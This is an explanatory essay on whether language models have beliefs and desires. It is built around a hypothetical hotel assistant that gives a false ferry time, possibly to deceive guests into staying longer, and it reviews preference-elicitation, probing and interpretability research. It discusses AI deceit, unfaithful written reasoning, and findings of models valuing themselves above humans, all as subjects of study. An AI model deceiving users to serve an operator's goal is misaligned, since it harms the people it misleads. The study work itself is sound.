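Hanne needs to change the conversation to choose between the explanations, because a hundred more runs of the same one would not help. She can delete the story about the harbourmaster, replace the question with "When does the last ferry from the island leave?", or replace the request to encourage longer stays with a request to help guests leave on time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern across these changes, where "nine" means that the false answer remains about as common as before and "eight" means that it largely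 disappears.

| Explanation | Story deleted | Question made exact | Request reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Nine | Nine | Nine |
| Deceit | Nine | Nine | Eight |
| Role-play | Eight | Nine | Nine |
| Misread question | Nine | Eight | Nine |

These predictions assume that only one explanation is correct. If the false answer becomes rarer after two of the changes, it may have had two causes. Any change to the text may also affect the answer for reasons unrelated to what the text means, so Hanne should also try changes that ought not to matter, such as replacing a sentence about towels with another of the same length.

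Chalmers (2025) says in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a model which stably gives the same wrong answer seems to have a false belief, while one whose answer varies or depends on the wording seems to make different judgements at different times. The assistant printed "Nine o'clock" in forty runs out of a hundred, so a settled false belief about the ferry does not explain its answers very well. But the variation could come from occasional deceit as well as from changing judgements.

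If the answer becomes "eight" only when Hanne reverses the hotel's request, this supports deceit, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Words about persuading guests to stay may just make late times more probable in the next sentence, without any connection to what happens to Tessa. According to Bennett's condition, a goal is a better explanation than a mechanism only if it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism covers. Hanne should therefore test cases where a false ferry time would not work. She could check whether the assistant tells a guest who already has the printed timetable that the buses to the harbour have stopped, or tells a guest with a car that the coast road is closed. A system that used such varied means to delay guests would be much more like a liar than one that only got ferry times wrong.

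Investigators working from records of a past incident cannot run such variations unless they can recreate the situation. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents (models that act over many steps, for example by running programs) and attributed a motive to them from the records. Such records show what a system did, but a motive also implies something about what it would have done in different circumstances.

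The records are more informative if they include reasoning that the system wrote down as it worked. But as Chalmers points out, such reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning it does not accurately reflect the process that produced the answer, and it is likely to leave out important steps. A written motive is therefore better treated as more behaviour to interpret than as direct evidence of the system's motive.

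The theorem about planners and rewards implies that even a complete list of what the assistant would print in every conversation would fit several accounts of its beliefs and desires. Chalmers, like the interpretationists, would exclude an account on which the assistant wants guests to catch their ferries but always acts against this desire, but more than one sensible account may remain. Herrmann and Levinstein note that we share no evolutionary or cultural history with language models, so the assumptions we use to choose between accounts of people's beliefs and desires are less reliable for these models.

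### Dispositionalism and interpretationism about language agents

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) asks which theories of belief and desire imply that existing AI systems have them. It focuses on language agents, which consist of a language model and a program that stores observations, goals and plans as English sentences and supplies the relevant ones to the model. Researchers put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited all the residents, asked them what they would like to do, and used their suggestions.

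Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first consider dispositionalism. On Robert Stalnaker's version, people desire something if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their beliefs were true. They believe something if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if it and their other beliefs were true. Each definition mentions the other state, so neither translates its term into non-mental words. But a dispositionalist can apply both definitions together to everything an agent is disposed to do, and the party planner seems to meet both.

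Interpretationists reach the same result by considering how we would explain the agent's behaviour. If we didn't attribute to it the goal of holding a party, we would struggle to connect its many conversations with the residents or make sense of its gradual preparations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable theory of these two kinds implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. Their conclusion does not cover theories on which belief requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. On Schwitzgebel's account, a system with the right behaviour and inferences but no experiences would be a borderline case of a believer.

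The agents also do well on theories that require internal representations. Ingrid thinks a belief is a sentence stored in the brain, and these agents have files of sentences about their observations and goals. However, a sentence that the program never retrieved would have no effect, and hardly anyone would call it a belief. The other sentences are good candidates because they affect the agent's plans and actions.

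These arguments show what the theories imply, which a critic may take as an objection to them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on some dispositionalist accounts a very simple learning program would have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. Lederman and Mahowald similarly emphasise that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism therefore attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

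DeVita's objection is strongest against versions that count anything as a believer if we can usefully describe it as one. It is weaker against versions that add something like Bennett's condition, since these can exclude the thermostat without excluding the party planner. Whether they include Hanne's assistant depends on how it would behave towards guests who had the timetable or a car.

Chatbots are a harder case than language agents because nobody has written their goals in a file. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether chatbots have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that chatbots meet key conditions for representation on several philosophical theories. The evidence for dispositions to act is less clear. It would have to show that the chatbots' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best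 explanation of them, and they do not regard the existing data as decisive.

Chalmers offers a way to describe the behaviour without settling any of this. He says that language models have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, roughly the states we would attribute to them if we interpreted their behaviour as we interpret one another's. Hanne could then report that the assistant quasi-believes the ferry leaves at eight. With this wording, engineers can avoid arguing about whether the assistant has a mind, but they still have to choose between the four explanations, because quasi-deceit and quasi-error predict different answers.

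### Preferences elicited by forced choice

Most research on language models' preferences has asked the models to choose between options. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 models, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the models to reply only with "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the results.

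Mazeika and colleagues then looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. On this assumption, a model picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

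Larger models chose more decisively and had fewer cycles, in which a model chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed cycles, compared with the quarter expected from coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense", and reported some disturbing values, including some models valuing themselves above humans.

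The rarity of cycles is good evidence that the models' answers follow an order, but much weaker evidence that the order reflects what the models want. Any rule that gives each option a score and picks the higher score will avoid cycles. A program that always chose the longer sentence would make transitive choices (ignoring ties), but nobody would say it wanted longer sentences. Pooling results from the two orders of presentation has a similar limitation. A model that always printed "A" would choose each outcome half the time, so it would look indifferent between them even though its answer didn't depend on the question.

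Later work has confirmed that the answers are orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models on four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted choices left out of the fitting 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and 88.9 per cent in the worst case. But the choices in Mazeika's experiment were hypothetical, and as the 2026 paper's title suggests, a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked without treating the higher-ranked ones as incentives.

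In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and created a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. If a model prefers the original outcome to some alternative, it should normally also prefer an improved version to that alternative. The experimenters used another language model to check that the steps were real improvements, and kept 100 ladders.

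Each version was paired with each of 30 fixed alternatives, and the model chose between them 20 times per pair, for a total of 420,000 trials per run. A ladder passed against a given alternative only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The results below are for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
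|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, which counts against the claim that coherence simply increases with scale. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers overstated how coherent the models' values are.

A ladder fails their test if the model chooses the fifth version in 48 per cent of trials and the fourth in 50 per cent, although such a small dip is weak evidence that its values are incoherent. A ladder also passes if the model chooses every version every time, even if the improvements make no difference to it. The percentages therefore do not measure what proportion of a model's values are coherent. Still, a failure rate above 25 per cent in even the best case is hard to reconcile with a single stable ranking.

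The difference between the columns also raises the question of which preferences belong to the model. The same network makes different choices when it writes out its reasoning first. People's choices also change when they stop to think, and we often take the considered choice to show what they really want. By that standard, the right-hand column would better show the model's preferences, provided that the reasoning improves its choices and doesn't merely make them more predictable.

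*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026) reported large inconsistencies in models' judgements of value. The answers depended on how the experimenters asked and on which model they used. The paper adds that people are inconsistent too, and that a question's wording affects how much they say they would pay for something. The useful comparison is therefore between a model's inconsistency and that of the people whose judgements it stands in for.

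On a dispositional theory, a desire has to show in behaviour across a wide range of situations, so answers to one type of question are only modest evidence of one. The forced-choice results would be much more persuasive if the models also worked harder, took more risks or gave up other things for the outcomes they ranked highly. Economists can offer people real prizes to test their preferences, but a language model can't receive payment and, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, might not care about money if it could.

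### Looking inside

Researchers have much better access to the inside of a language model than to the inside of a brain. Chalmers compares their position with Lewis's thought experiment about interpreting a man when we already know all the physical facts about him. An engineer can come close to having the equivalent information about an AI system. Chalmers proposes a research programme called "propositional interpretability", which would work out a system's propositional attitudes from its computations. Its long-term goal is "thought logging", in which the log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

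One method uses a probe, a separate program that receives some of the model's internal activity but not the text that produced it. Researchers train the probe to distinguish the activity that accompanies true sentences from the activity that accompanies false ones. If the probe then succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains information about which sentences are true, and one might conclude that the probe detects the model's beliefs.

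Herrmann and Levinstein explain why this conclusion would be premature. In earlier work, they examined a probe that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Its accuracy on a set of common facts had been over 80 per cent. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", it fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The probe had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't a general representation of truth.

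They propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for sentences that mean the same, and for negations and combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
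- **Use:** the model uses it, as one would use a belief, in determining what to print.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering the internal activity that seems to carry it. Suppose someone asks a model what to take outside in the rain, and it recommends an umbrella. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing the activity that seems to represent "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that it represents the sentence as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. But a belief affects a model's outputs only in combination with other things, just as Ruth's belief about the rain affected her behaviour only in combination with her desires. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive will both do better with true beliefs, but they will give quite different answers. Researchers who don't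 know a model's aims therefore cannot say exactly what effect a change of belief should have.

The clearest successes come from systems whose task we understand. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. Using a probe, the researchers could identify from the network's activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity for one square from "black" to "white", the network's moves became more appropriate for a white piece there. They could recognise this because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal, whereas no such rules determine what someone should say if they believe that the last ferry leaves at eight.

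### Why a probe's label needs interpretation

Researchers choose the label "true" for the pattern of activity that a probe detects, and some other label may fit equally well. Most sentences that researchers know to be true are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so the probe might be detecting either of these properties instead. Difficult sentences would better distinguish truth from these properties, but if scientists disagree about a sentence, researchers often don't know whether it is true and so can't use it to check the probe.

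Researchers choose a label using principles that resemble those Liv used. Herrmann and Levinstein connect their accuracy requirement with the principle of charity, because the requirement assumes that a model that performs well has largely true beliefs about suitable questions. Chalmers distinguishes two further principles. According to the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. For example, it might carry information about cats because it becomes active when they are present. According to the second, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, for example to talk about cats. Chalmers reports that many philosophers now think a complete theory would need both.

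Behavioural tests can support different descriptions of what an AI system believes. Researchers found what appeared to be a model's record of the Eiffel Tower's location and changed it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the change affected more than one sentence. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". It is doubtful whether the model now believed that the tower was in Rome, because its behaviour was not consistent in the way a believer's would be.

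Another method finds units that are active for recognisable subjects. In a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, one unit was active for texts and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activity made the model talk obsessively about the bridge. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is reasonable, although other bridges can activate the unit too. But identifying a concept is not enough to identify a belief or a goal. Chalmers notes that if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we identified the whole sentence, we would still need to know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it.

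Some content may depend only on things outside the system. Suppose a company runs hotels on two islands and uses a copy of the same assistant in each. The last ferry leaves each island at eight, and the two copies have identical instructions. If a guest at each hotel asks about the last ferry in the same words, the two networks may go through the same states, yet the answers are about different ferries. No probe of the networks could show the difference, just as nothing in Oscar's head showed that his word "water" referred to H₂O. Chalmers suggests that researchers can either include facts about the surroundings in the evidence or settle for narrow content, such as "the last ferry from here".

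Omar could accept all these methods and still hold that only dispositions determine content. He would see a probe as a quick way to learn what a system would do in situations nobody has tried. Ingrid would think that a probe sometimes reveals differences in belief that could never show up in behaviour. We can't tell from the experiments who is right, because researchers check their labels partly by whether the system then behaves as they would expect if the label were correct.

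### What inner evidence can rule out

Researchers can use an uncertain label to rule out some explanations. If they found that a system merely looked up its replies in a stored list, like Block's machine, they could stop asking what it believed. Evidence from inside a system can also rule out a particular explanation of an answer. If Hanne suspects that the request to encourage longer stays caused the false answer, she can block the request's effect inside the network and leave everything else unchanged. If the system still answers "Nine o'clock" just as often, the request was not needed to produce that answer.

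She could also look for signs that the assistant had information about the correct time. Suppose a well-tested probe of its internal activity indicates "eight" during the runs that end in "Nine o'clock", and that when she changes this activity to indicate "seven", the assistant plans guests' journeys to the harbour an hour earlier. Simple error would then be a poor explanation, because the assistant had the correct information and could use it.

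Even if Hanne found the right departure time inside the network, it would not follow that the assistant was being deceitful. It might be playing a role, as an actor who plays a harbourmaster in 1950 still knows the actual time, or it might have misread the question. To rule out these explanations, Hanne would have to delete the story and make the question exact.
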